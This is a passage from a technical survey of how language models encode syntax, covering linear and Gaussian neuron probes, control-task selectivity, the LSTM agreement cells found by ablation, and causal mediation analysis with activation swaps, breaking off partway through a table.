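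On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real part-of-speech tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer did about as well on the real tags, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random ones right, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy on the real tags reveals much less about ELMo. These results are one reason why studies of individual neurons rely on linear probes. The other is that ranking the neurons requires one weight per neuron and label, which a linear probe has.

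When Durrani and colleagues restricted BERT's probes to the best neurons, selectivity rose from 14.5 to 31.7 for parts of speech and from 7.3 to 15.1 for CCG. They take this as a sign that the selected neurons encode the property and leave the probe less capacity to memorise. But cutting the number of inputs should raise selectivity somewhat whichever neurons are kept, because memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many dimensions. Hewitt and Liang similarly raised their probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 by shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units.

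Control tasks have their own weakness. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompts scored 74.5% on random tags and ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other test had suggested that it was the best. The paper attributes this to the mistaken assumption that a model's vectors cannot contain the answer to a random task. The vectors encode which word is present, and that alone determines the random tag. Selectivity is still a standard check, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context.

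### Choosing neurons by how they perform together

Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) point out another drawback of ranking neurons by weight in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*. The weights depend on how strongly neurons correlate, how much their values vary, and how heavily the classifier penalises large weights. They instead picked the neuron that best predicted the property, then repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the prediction. This search skips exact copies of neurons already chosen, because they add nothing.

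Selecting neurons this way is far too slow with an ordinary probe, because finding 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates would mean training more than 37,000 probes for each property. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this by using a probe based on Gaussian distributions. For each value v of a property, such as singular or plural, they estimated the mean μ and covariance Σ of the vectors h of all words with that value. By Bayes' rule, P(v | h) is proportional to P(v) times the Gaussian density of h under v. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, they deleted the other neurons' entries from μ and their rows and columns from Σ, which requires no new training.

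They applied the probe to the last layer of multilingual BERT in 36 languages, testing for morphological properties, which concern the form of the word itself, such as its tense, case, gender or number. They scored each set of neurons by estimating how much of the uncertainty about the property it removes. This measure is more informative than accuracy. In Latin, for example, the probe was right about 65% of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done just as well.

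Two of BERT's 768 neurons largely separated past from present tense in English. On average, about 35 neurons were enough to capture most of what the probe could extract about a property. fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, needed only about 10 dimensions for the same properties. BERT's encoding is therefore sparse, but less concentrated than fastText's.

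The method's weak point is its assumption that activations follow a Gaussian distribution, which is false for some neurons. In some cases the estimated information began to fall as the search added neurons. The true amount cannot fall, because an extra neuron can always be ignored. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore reported the highest estimate from any smaller set. Their numbers are lower bounds on the information in the chosen neurons, and the search may have missed informative neurons with non-Gaussian activations.

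*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) removed the assumption by training one linear probe on randomly drawn subsets of neurons, with all other neurons set to zero. The probe learns weights that work reasonably well for any subset, unlike the classifier of Dalvi and colleagues, which always trains on the full set. Across 29 combinations of language and property, it generally recovered more information than either earlier method. The most informative neurons overlapped strongly between languages, especially for number and gender.

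### Good probes with bad rankings

All these studies judge a ranking of neurons by how well a probe performs using the top-ranked ones. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They separated the two by testing each probe with the other probe's ranking.

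Antverg and Belinkov compared the weight-based ranking, the Gaussian ranking and a new one called Probeless, which uses no classifier. For number, Probeless computes each neuron's average value over plural words and over singular words, and ranks the neurons by the size of the difference. For a property with more than two values, it adds up the differences over all pairs. They then ran a linear probe and a Gaussian probe on the top neurons from each ranking, from each ranking reversed, and from a random ordering. They tested 156 settings, each combining one of nine languages, one of thirteen morphological properties and one of three layers of multilingual BERT.

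In almost half of the settings, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In many of the others, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking beat the linear probe with its own best ranking. The Gaussian probe was less selective, and Antverg and Belinkov attribute its success to memorisation. This helped most with parts of speech, where pronouns, determiners and other small closed classes make up much of the data. In the remaining settings, the Gaussian probe did poorly, sometimes scoring below always guessing the most common value, and the linear probe beat it even when using the worst neurons first.

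So if one study needs 35 neurons to decode a property and another needs 100, the models may not differ. The rankings were still informative, since each probe generally did better with a ranking than with its reverse. For small sets of neurons, even the linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, but for large sets its own ranking was better. One would expect this if the step-by-step search finds a few informative neurons and then misses others whose activations do not fit a Gaussian. Probeless was usually the worst of the three rankings.

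### From encoded to used

Antverg and Belinkov's other objection is that probes detect what neurons encode, whether or not the model uses it. To test for use, they changed the top neurons of each ranking partway through the model and looked at the word it produced at that position. For tense, they wanted "makes" to become "made". They counted a change as correct only if the result was a form of the same word and the property had changed. "Make" would not count because it is still present tense, and "prepared" would not count because it is a different verb.

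Setting neurons to zero did almost nothing. In most settings they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 without raising the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or punctuation, so the damage had nothing to do with the property. (Zero may in any case be an unusual value for a neuron.)

Their alternative was to shift each neuron towards the average for the opposite value:

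new value = old value + α × (average for the target value − average for the current value)

The factor α was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and decreased to 0 for the lowest-ranked. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions changed in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons produced a 1% error rate and no changes of the intended kind. These neurons can clearly affect gender, but the small effect of zeroing them suggests that other neurons also carry the information.

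Probeless, the weakest ranking in the probing tests, usually produced the most intended changes, and with the fewest neurons. The Gaussian ranking, which had picked the best small sets of neurons for probing, was usually the worst. In XLM-R, another multilingual transformer, the weight-based ranking did about as well as Probeless, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

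The comparison is not quite fair to the other rankings, however, because the intervention shifts each neuron according to the difference between its two averages, which is also what Probeless ranks by. For a property with two values, the top Probeless neurons are therefore the ones that the intervention moves furthest, and they may not be the ones that the model uses most. An α of 8 also moves the top neuron by eight times the difference between its averages for, say, masculine and feminine words. The results show that later layers respond to these neurons, but the response to such extreme values may not reflect how the model handles ordinary sentences.

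Antverg and Belinkov's experiment is even further from testing syntax. They did not hide any words from the model, so it was reproducing a word it had just received as input. Shifting the neurons changed the form of that word, whereas agreement requires the number of one word to affect another. Even in this simpler task, English number was one of the hardest properties to control. Shifting the top Probeless neurons gave the intended change in only 6% to 17% of predictions, depending on the layer, compared with 34% to 46% for English tense.

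### Later work on neuron probes

Later methods improved the selection. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trains a series of probes, each on the neurons with the largest weights in the previous probe, until only k neurons are left. Retraining at every step eases the problem of duplicate neurons splitting the weight between them, because when some are dropped, the others take over their weight. For small k, the paper also gives a method that can find the provably best classifier among the neurons that pass a first filter. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) compares methods by how well their neuron rankings agree. In every layer of RoBERTa, Probeless scored highest and the Gaussian method scored far below the rest. But methods with the same bias will also agree, so agreement is a poor measure of correctness.

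Most of this work uses coordinates of a layer's output, but there is little reason in the architecture to treat these as natural units. Two studies of larger models used MLP activations instead. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) ranked all 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama2-7B by how well their activations indicated various language skills, then trained probes on sets of 64 neurons from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy fell only gradually down the ranking, and even the lowest-ranked sets beat a random baseline. The tasks were not specifically syntactic, but the result makes it unlikely that redundancy comes only from counting the same residual coordinate in many layers.

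*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified the MLP neurons that contributed most to predicting the next word in Llama-3-8B, which has 14,336 such neurons in each of 32 layers, and tested whether they were associated with nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. On a separate set of sentences, a classifier could reliably predict the next word's part of speech from these key neurons alone. This comes closer to showing that the model uses the information than a probe of the current word does, although helping to predict nouns in general is still far from encoding a rule of syntax.

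The smallest sets so far come from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which trained probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Using the λ₁ penalty to select neurons, it found that about 10 of them, or 0.01% of the total, were enough for a probe to work well. Random sets of the same size carried some of the signal, but the selected neurons' advantage grew as the sets got smaller. A large random sample can therefore obscure how concentrated the information is, which may partly explain why Arps and colleagues saw so little difference between their top and bottom neurons at 20%.

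However, comparing the 10 best neurons with random neurons tests only the ranking. To test whether the neurons themselves are special, we need to compare them with the 10 best coordinates after a random rotation.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) analysed 147 probing studies and found that probes tended to be more accurate for agreement and parts of speech than for argument structure (which noun phrases a verb requires) and words like "any". However, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) studied 32 transformers in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* and found that how well a probe could extract syntactic structure from a model did not predict how well the model did on targeted tests of English syntax.

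## Switching neurons off

If a network relies on a few neurons for agreement, switching them off should make it choose the wrong verb form. Researchers can choose which neurons to switch off by using a probe's ranking or by finding those that respond to ungrammatical sentences. Lakretz and colleagues could instead test every cell, because their LSTM had only two layers of 650 cells. It had been trained only to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. They held one cell's output at zero throughout each sentence, measured agreement, restored the cell, and repeated this for all 1,300 cells. Their result is still the strongest evidence that a language model can encode syntactic information in single neurons, though transformers may work differently from LSTMs.

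### Two cells out of 1,300

The test sentences came from templates, with 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which the network assigned a higher probability to the correct verb than to the incorrect one. A dash marks a loss of less than ten percentage points.

| Sentence up to the verb | Intact | Without cell 776 | Without cell 988 |
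|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

With cell 776 switched off, the network does no better than chance (50%) on "The boys near the car". Cell 776 matters only for plural subjects and cell 988 only for singular ones. Switching off any other single cell does not consistently reduce accuracy on the hard sentences to about chance.

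The templates were important for finding the second cell, 988. On Linzen and colleagues' Wikipedia sentences, which mix many constructions, removing cell 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing cell 988 had no comparable effect.

### How the cells hold on to number

Lakretz and colleagues recorded the gates and contents of both cells as the network read sentences such as "The boy near the cars". At "boy", cell 988's forget gate falls, clearing the old content, and its input gate lets in a strongly negative value. The cell then keeps this value past "cars", much as in the scheme described earlier for "the keys to the cabinet". At a plural subject, cell 988's input gate stays mostly shut, and cell 776 goes through the same steps instead.

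Cell 988's negative value still raises the score of "greets", because its weights to singular verb forms are also negative. The two cells inhibit each other, so normally only one of them is strongly active.

The recordings match this ideal scheme except that the input gates close one word late. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns. In "the boy scouts", for instance, the second noun determines the number of the whole phrase, so a gate that shut right after "boy" would store the wrong number.

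Something in the network has to track the structure of the sentence for the gates to move at the right words. Lakretz and colleagues searched for this tracking separately, using the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", this number climbs to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". It tends to grow with a word's position, so they sampled the words to remove the correlation. A linear model then predicted the number from the network's activity with an R² of 0.85, accounting for 85% of the variance.

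A few cells in this model had unusually large weights. The activity of one of them, cell 1150, rises from the subject to the verb and drops sharply right after the verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number cells are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the mean of all other incoming weights, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While cell 1150 is active, it therefore pushes both number cells to keep their current values instead of updating them at new nouns.

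This is good evidence that the network follows sentence structure rather than just copying the number of a nearby noun. The evidence for cell 1150 itself is weaker than for the number cells, because it comes from recordings and weights. Removing cell 1150 alone did not have the consistent effect that removing 776 or 988 had. Other cells presumably help to control the gates. Removing the whole group of syntax cells reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor more than removing random groups did, although in one condition the difference was only marginally significant.

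### A distributed code for the latest noun

Neither number cell is necessary for "The boys greet", so the network must also encode number elsewhere. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of all the other cells at the subject, then applied it at later words. Its score was the area under the curve, which is 1 if the classifier always ranks plural subjects above singular ones, 0.5 if it guesses, and 0 if it always ranks them the wrong way round. In sentences with an attractor, the score started high and fell to about 0 at the second noun, because the other cells had switched to encoding that noun's number. Classifiers trained on cell 776 or cell 988 alone kept a high score up to the verb.

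This short-range code is more distributed. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten cells in the second layer involved in it, and removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy sentences more than removing random groups of ten did. When the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range cells nearly always still encoded the correct number. Interference from the short-range cells might explain such errors.

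So the LSTM encodes number in both a local code and a distributed one, and only the local code persists across attractors. A classifier that reads number at the subject would find it in many cells, while ablation on hard sentences identifies two.

### Other languages and nested sentences

Two special cells in one network could be an accident of training, so Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights (*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, 2020). They ranked each network's cells by the damage caused by removing each one alone, then removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two cells were removed, and every network fell to chance after fewer than four. In 19 of the 20 networks,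 the top cell stored grammatical number across the attractor much as the English cells do. Seven of those networks used one cell for both singular and plural, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular.

Removing still more cells lowered average accuracy on these sentences to about 10%. A network with no information about number and no preference would score 50%, so the damaged networks were nearly always choosing the singular. The singular is the networks' default, and the special cells mainly override it.

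Gender agreement also depends heavily on a few cells. In the Italian networks, removing three cells brought accuracy on gender agreement across an attractor to 56% for masculine subjects and 52% for feminine ones. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, tested eight French LSTMs on phrases like "la robe avec le sac est bleue" ("the dress with the bag is blue"), where the adjective must match the feminine "robe" despite the masculine "sac". Each network had one to five cells whose removal significantly disrupted agreement, by more than 40% in some constructions. The same cells were used for adjectives and past participles, which suggests that they encode gender in general, not just for one kind of word.

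Removing these cells harmed feminine agreement far more than masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default and that the networks may encode it diffusely. But ablation provides little evidence about where a default is encoded, because a network that defaults to masculine forms when information is missing will pass the masculine test even if the ablation has destroyed all its information about the noun's gender.

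The Italian study also used the two-cell mechanism to predict a previously untested failure. In "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters", the network has to store the number of "boy" until "knows" and, within that span, the number of "farmer" until "watches". If the few long-range cells are already storing the number of "boy", only the short-range code is left for "farmer", and "fathers" will overwrite it. The network should therefore get "watches" wrong, even though "watches" is closer to its subject than "knows" is.

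The results of Lakretz and colleagues matched this prediction. When the two subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, apparently because it used the stored number of the outer subject. It stayed above chance on the outer verb, and on the inner verb when the researchers left out "near the fathers". The 61 Italian speakers who took a version of the test also made more errors on the inner verb, but stayed slightly above chance. A correct prediction about new sentences supports the mechanism better than another ablation on the old ones would have.

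Lakretz and colleagues speculate that an LSTM's gates favour local codes. A gate acts on one cell at a time, so the network can most easily protect a piece of information from later words by storing it in a single cell. In the terms used for transformers, gating gives LSTM cells a privileged basis. The explanation is plausible but untested, and it gives a reason to doubt that transformers, which have no such memory cells, would store number in the same way.

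### Tracing influence through the same LSTM

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) found the same two English cells without ablation, in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They took the midpoint between the input vectors for "boy" and "boys" as a version of the noun without number. They then moved the input in small steps from this point to the real noun, and at each step computed how sensitive the output was to the change. They measured the output as the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

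The chain rule of calculus splits this sensitivity into separate contributions from every path through the network. For example, if an output is 2a + 3b, with a = x and b = 4x, its derivative with respect to x is 14, of which 2 comes through a and 12 through b. In "The boys near the car", 6,946 paths run through the gates of the LSTM from the subject to the verb. One path carried more of the positive influence than any other, about 5% for plural subjects and 10% for singular ones. It runs through the first layer into the second layer's cell contents, where it stays until the verb. Lu and colleagues then divided this path's influence among the second layer's 650 cells, and found that cells 776 and 988 had the most.

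Their results differ from the ablations in two ways. Both cells were influential for singular and plural subjects, and they were influential even when the verb came right after the subject. The second difference is easy to reconcile with the ablations. In "The boys greet", the network uses the two cells but doesn't need them, because the short-range code is enough.

The first difference may arise because switching off a cell means setting it to zero. Cell 776 stores a strongly negative value for plural subjects and a value near zero for singular ones. Setting it to zero therefore changes it a lot after "boys" but hardly at all after "boy", even if the network relies on its value in both cases. Lu and colleagues make the related objection that zero need not be the network's neutral state for number.

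They also tested the main path by fixing gates at their average values. When they fixed everything between subject and verb except the path from the subject, accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car" was 70%, down from 87% in the intact network. When they fixed only that path, accuracy was 51%. Fixing the corresponding path from the second noun raised accuracy to 93%, because attractors like "car" send the wrong number along the same path. These results support the proposed path, but each test kept or fixed the values of all cells at a given word, so they do not show that two cells are enough.

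### Do transformers have such neurons?

Transformers share one of the LSTM's failures. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 transformer, on nested English sentences. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb of sentences like "The keys that the man holds are red". They did worse than chance when three more words separated that verb from its subject, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds".

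The LSTM failed both when the inner subject was singular between plural nouns and when it was plural between singular ones, but GPT-2 fell below chance only in the first case. All the models leaned towards plural verbs, and that preference may explain part of GPT-2's failure. The results therefore don't establish that GPT-2 also has a few number neurons that the outer subject occupies, and Lakretz and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

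*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart in large transformers to the LSTM ablations. The researchers worked with MLP neurons, but changed only part of what each neuron does. A neuron's pre-activation is its value before the nonlinear function. ReLU would turn every negative pre-activation into zero, but many current models use smoother functions such as SiLU, which multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)). SiLU turns −1 into about −0.27 and −5 into about −0.03, so negative pre-activations still have small but different effects on the rest of the model.

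Kong and colleagues chose their neurons without any grammatical labels. They measured how far the distribution of each neuron's pre-activations was from a Gaussian and took the most extreme 1% in each layer. Such neurons tend to have very different pre-activations for inputs that are otherwise similar. The researchers then set these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero and left the positive ones unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, this affects about 143 neurons per layer, or some 4,600 in total.

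Any damage to a model might harm its grammar, so they needed a control that did equal damage overall. They measured damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. To match the perplexity of the targeted intervention, they had to apply the same change to 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral 7B and 20% in Qwen3 8B, starting with the most Gaussian. The table shows accuracy on BLiMP and on TSE, a larger set of minimal pairs that covers agreement, reflexives like "himself" and words like "any".

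| Accuracy in % | Intact | Least Gaussian 1% | Random 1% | Control with equal perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
| Llama, TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral, BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| Mistral, TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen, BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen, TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

On TSE, the targeted intervention on 1% of neurons removed most of Llama's and Mistral's advantage over guessing, while the much larger control did no harm. On eight tests of other abilities, such as science questions and common sense, the control did more harm, lowering Llama's scores by about 11 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the targeted intervention.

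The evidence for a specifically grammatical population of neurons is less clear than this suggests. Llama lost 3.7 points on BLiMP, about the same as its average loss on the non-grammatical tests. Like TSE, BLiMP tests agreement and words like "any", so it is odd that TSE scores fell so much more. In Qwen, the targeted intervention damaged both grammatical and non-grammatical abilities slightly more than the control did, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge.

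The neurons also seem to do something different from cells 776 and 988. One that Kong and colleagues examined in a smaller model, Pythia 1.4B, separates the preposition "for" from the determiner "the", and others pick out "and", punctuation or past-tense verbs. In Llama, the early layers were the most sensitive to the intervention, which mainly made determiners, auxiliaries and punctuation harder to predict. These neurons may supply basic information about word classes that many grammatical rules depend on. If so, syntax would depend on a sparse set of neurons, but this would not show that particular neurons encode whether the subject is singular or plural.

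A transformer also has to use attention to move grammatical number from the subject to the verb, and ablating MLP neurons does not test this directly. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes an experiment with two-layer transformers trained only on agreement. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb's position to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%. The fourth run also used the first layer, so blocking that one connection was not enough. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a single attention head that carries number in the larger Pythia-1B, and individual MLP neurons that promote or suppress singular and plural verbs.

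### Backups

Ablating neurons one at a time misses those that have a backup. Suppose that two neurons both have the value 1 after a plural subject and −1 after a singular one, and that the next layer adds their values and limits the result to between −1 and 1. After a plural subject, the sum is 2 and the result is 1. If either neuron is set to zero, the sum is 1 and the result is still 1, so each neuron seems useless when tested alone. If both are set to zero, the result is 0 and all of the information is lost.

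Testing every pair of cells would find two that back each other up, but 1,300 cells form 844,350 pairs and about 118 billion groups of four. The Italian study avoided testing every combination by removing cells in order of their individual effects. This method can't find such a pair, because each cell has an individual effect of zero and ranks at the bottom. The few cells that ablation finds in an LSTM are therefore the ones without a backup, and more cells may encode the same information.

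De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, searched directly for groups of cells in the same English LSTM. They trained a mask to select which cells to overwrite, and a new value for each, so that changing as few cells as possible would reverse the network's choice of verb. Overwriting three or four cells at every word reversed more than 99% of choices. Cell 776 was in the group in all 25 runs and cell 988 in 44% of them. But the first-layer cells 79 and 498, which had not stood out in the single ablations, were also in the group every time. This shows that the network responds to those two cells, but not that it needs them, because De Cao and colleagues chose the new values to change the verb.

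Redundancy can be far more extensive in transformers. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, split the 768 coordinates of BERT's fourth layer into two halves and estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the sentence's syntax tree. The first half contained about 2.2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), the second 2.6, and the two together only 2.7. Most of the information in each half was therefore also in the other. The estimates come from a separate neural network trained for the purpose, so they show what is encoded but not whether BERT itself could manage with one half.

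This redundancy can also make a model seem not to use syntax. Tucker and colleagues studied sentences like "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", where BERT fills in the verb. If the man saw only the girl, the dog is the subject of a new clause and the verb is singular. They trained a probe to read sentence structure from BERT's activations, then adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the other structure. With an ordinary probe for depth, the verb BERT predicted hardly changed.

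The probe may have learned to read one copy of the information while BERT was using another. To prevent this, Tucker and colleagues hid a random part of the activations from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to use every copy. Adjusting the activations with these "dropout probes" shifted BERT's verb predictions much more, and in the direction that fitted the new structure. The effect also appeared in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, where earlier work had found none. It was still absent in two other versions, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Those versions may not use the information, or the better probe could also be missing it.

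The same redundancy could explain why Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of BERT's coordinates with so little effect.

### Necessary for another reason

Ablating a neuron can also do harm when the neuron does not encode number, as with neuron D in the invented four-neuron network. LSTM gates are a more realistic example. Suppose a number cell's forget gate is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and a syntax cell contributes 4 to s while all the others contribute nothing. The gate is then 0.98, and after the three words "to the cabinet" the cell keeps about 95% of its content. If we set the syntax cell to zero, the gate drops to 0.5 and only 12.5% remains. Agreement would get much worse, even though the syntax cell has the same value for "key" and "keys".

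Accuracy after ablation doesn't distinguish these two kinds of cell. Lakretz and colleagues could distinguish them because they had also recorded the cells' activity and examined their output weights. Cells 776 and 988 have opposite weights to singular and plural verbs, and cell 1150 does not. Kong and colleagues have less of this kind of evidence for their thousands of neurons, so their results show more about which neurons grammar depends on than about what those neurons encode.

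### What to put in a neuron's place

Ablating a neuron means replacing its value with another, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If a neuron's normal values lie between 5 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers input unlike anything they had in training, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the information removed. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) applies this argument to whole attention heads and MLPs, where zeroing was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance.

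Kong and colleagues tried to separate the loss of information from such side effects by reversing the sign of the negative outputs instead of removing them. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised Llama's perplexity from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than zeroing them did. They conclude that the sign carries essential information. But the reversal gives neurons positive outputs where training had always produced negative ones, so it may be an even clearer case of pushing the model into a state it never otherwise enters.

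The usual remedy is to replace the neuron's value with its average, which works well for a neuron whose values lie between 5 and 6. It works less well for a neuron that is 1 after plural subjects and −1 after singular ones, because the average may be a value that the neuron never takes. The average also depends on the sentences used to calculate it. If two thirds of their subjects are singular, the average is −1/3, and the ablation slightly favours singular verbs.

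*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that, in image-recognition networks, setting units to their average did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that keeps the model's performance as high as possible, which gives a lower estimate of how much the model needs the component. Even the best constant can create unrealistic combinations with the values of other neurons. If two neurons are always both 1 or both −1, fixing one of them at any value will create pairs of values that no sentence produces.

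## Swapping neuron activations between matched sentences

An activation swap replaces a neuron's value with its value from another real sentence, instead of zero or an average. For example, the researcher can give a neuron at "key" the value it has at "keys" and measure how far the model's preference shifts towards "are". Later layers received such values during training, but the swapped value may still be inconsistent with other neurons that keep their singular values.

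Swaps also reveal some backups that ablation misses. In the earlier example of two neurons that back each other up, zeroing one left the capped sum of their values at 1. Swapping one changes its value from 1 to −1, so the sum falls to 0, revealing the neuron's influence. With three such neurons, the sum is still 1 after one swap, so the influence stays hidden. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls such cases overdetermined and recommends searching over sets of components instead of single ones. But Mueller concedes that the effects of components in neural networks usually add together, which makes each component detectable, and that nobody had yet found true overdetermination in a large language model.

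### Total and indirect effects

These experiments use causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains it with a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin. The drug affects their health directly, and also indirectly through the aspirin, which is the mediator. In a language model, the cause is a change to the sentence, the outcome is the model's preference between two words, and any neuron in between can be a mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) credits the 2020 paper, which studied gender bias, with making causal experiments on neurons popular.

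Finlayson, Mueller and colleagues (2021) applied the method to agreement in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*. They measure the model's preference by a ratio y, the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. For "The key to the cabinet", y is P(are)/P(is), and a good model has a y well below 1. The same fraction is then used for the changed sentence, where "are" has become the right form:

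total effect = y(subject changed) / y(original) − 1

indirect effect of a neuron = y(original, neuron swapped) / y(original) − 1

Suppose that y is 0.1 for "The key to the cabinet" and 8 for "The keys to the cabinet". The total effect is 8/0.1 − 1 = 79. A neuron with no influence on the verb has an indirect effect of 0. If swapping another neuron's activation raises y from 0.1 to 0.3, that neuron's indirect effect is 0.3/0.1 − 1 = 2. A negative value means the swap pushes the model away from the verb that fits the new subject.

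The total effect does not measure accuracy. If y moved from 2 to 160, the total effect would again be 79, even though the model would be choosing "are" for the singular sentence.

### How single scores hide a distributed code

Both effects are defined by ratios, and the contributions of separate neurons to a ratio tend to multiply. If 100 neurons contribute equally to log y and together multiply y by 80, each one alone multiplies it by 80^(1/100), or about 1.045. Each neuron's indirect effect is then about 0.045, and the 100 effects sum to about 4.5, although swapping all 100 neurons together has an effect of 79. The table shows the results for other numbers of neurons sharing the same total effect.

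| Neurons sharing the effect equally | Indirect effect of each | Sum | All swapped together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 79 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 | 79 |
| 100 | 0.045 | 4.5 | 79 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 | 4.4 | 79 |

Swapping neurons one at a time makes a localised code easy to spot, but the individual scores in a distributed code are so small that a researcher could mistake them for noise. Adding up the scores hardly helps, because the sum is nearly the same for a code spread over ten neurons as for one spread over a thousand. Swapping a set of neurons together also has little effect until the set is almost complete. Swapping 50 of the 100 neurons has an effect of 7.9, a tenth of the total, and it takes 85 to reach half.

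The opposite experiment overstates a neuron's contribution. It changes the subject but holds the neuron at its original value, which measures the direct effect, the part that does not pass through that neuron. With one of the 100 neurons held, the effect is 75.6 instead of 79. By this measure the neuron accounts for 3.4, about 76 times its indirect effect. On a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 1% in both experiments.

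Vig and colleagues found this gap in real models. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", which in one example rose from 0.14 to 13.1. Across all their sentences, the indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 Small summed to 4.0, while swapping all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. They conclude that the neurons amplify one another. But the gap would be much the same if each neuron contributed independently to the logarithm of the ratio. An effect of 112.3 corresponds to multiplying the ratio by 113.3, and the natural logarithm of 113.3 is about 4.7, close to the sum of 4.0.

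### Six sentence structures

Finlayson and colleagues generated 300 sentence openings for each of six structures and swapped the activation of one neuron at a time. They counted each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, so these neurons belong to the residual stream. In each layer, they averaged the indirect effects of the 5% of neurons with the highest scores. The table gives the results for GPT-2.

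| Structure | Example, with the correct verb | Layers with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | The highest |
| Inside a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | The highest |
| After one adverb | The kids gently admire | Embeddings and upper-middle layers |
| After two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | Embeddings and upper-middle layers |
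| After a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | Embeddings and upper-middle layers |
| After a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | Embeddings and upper-middle layers |

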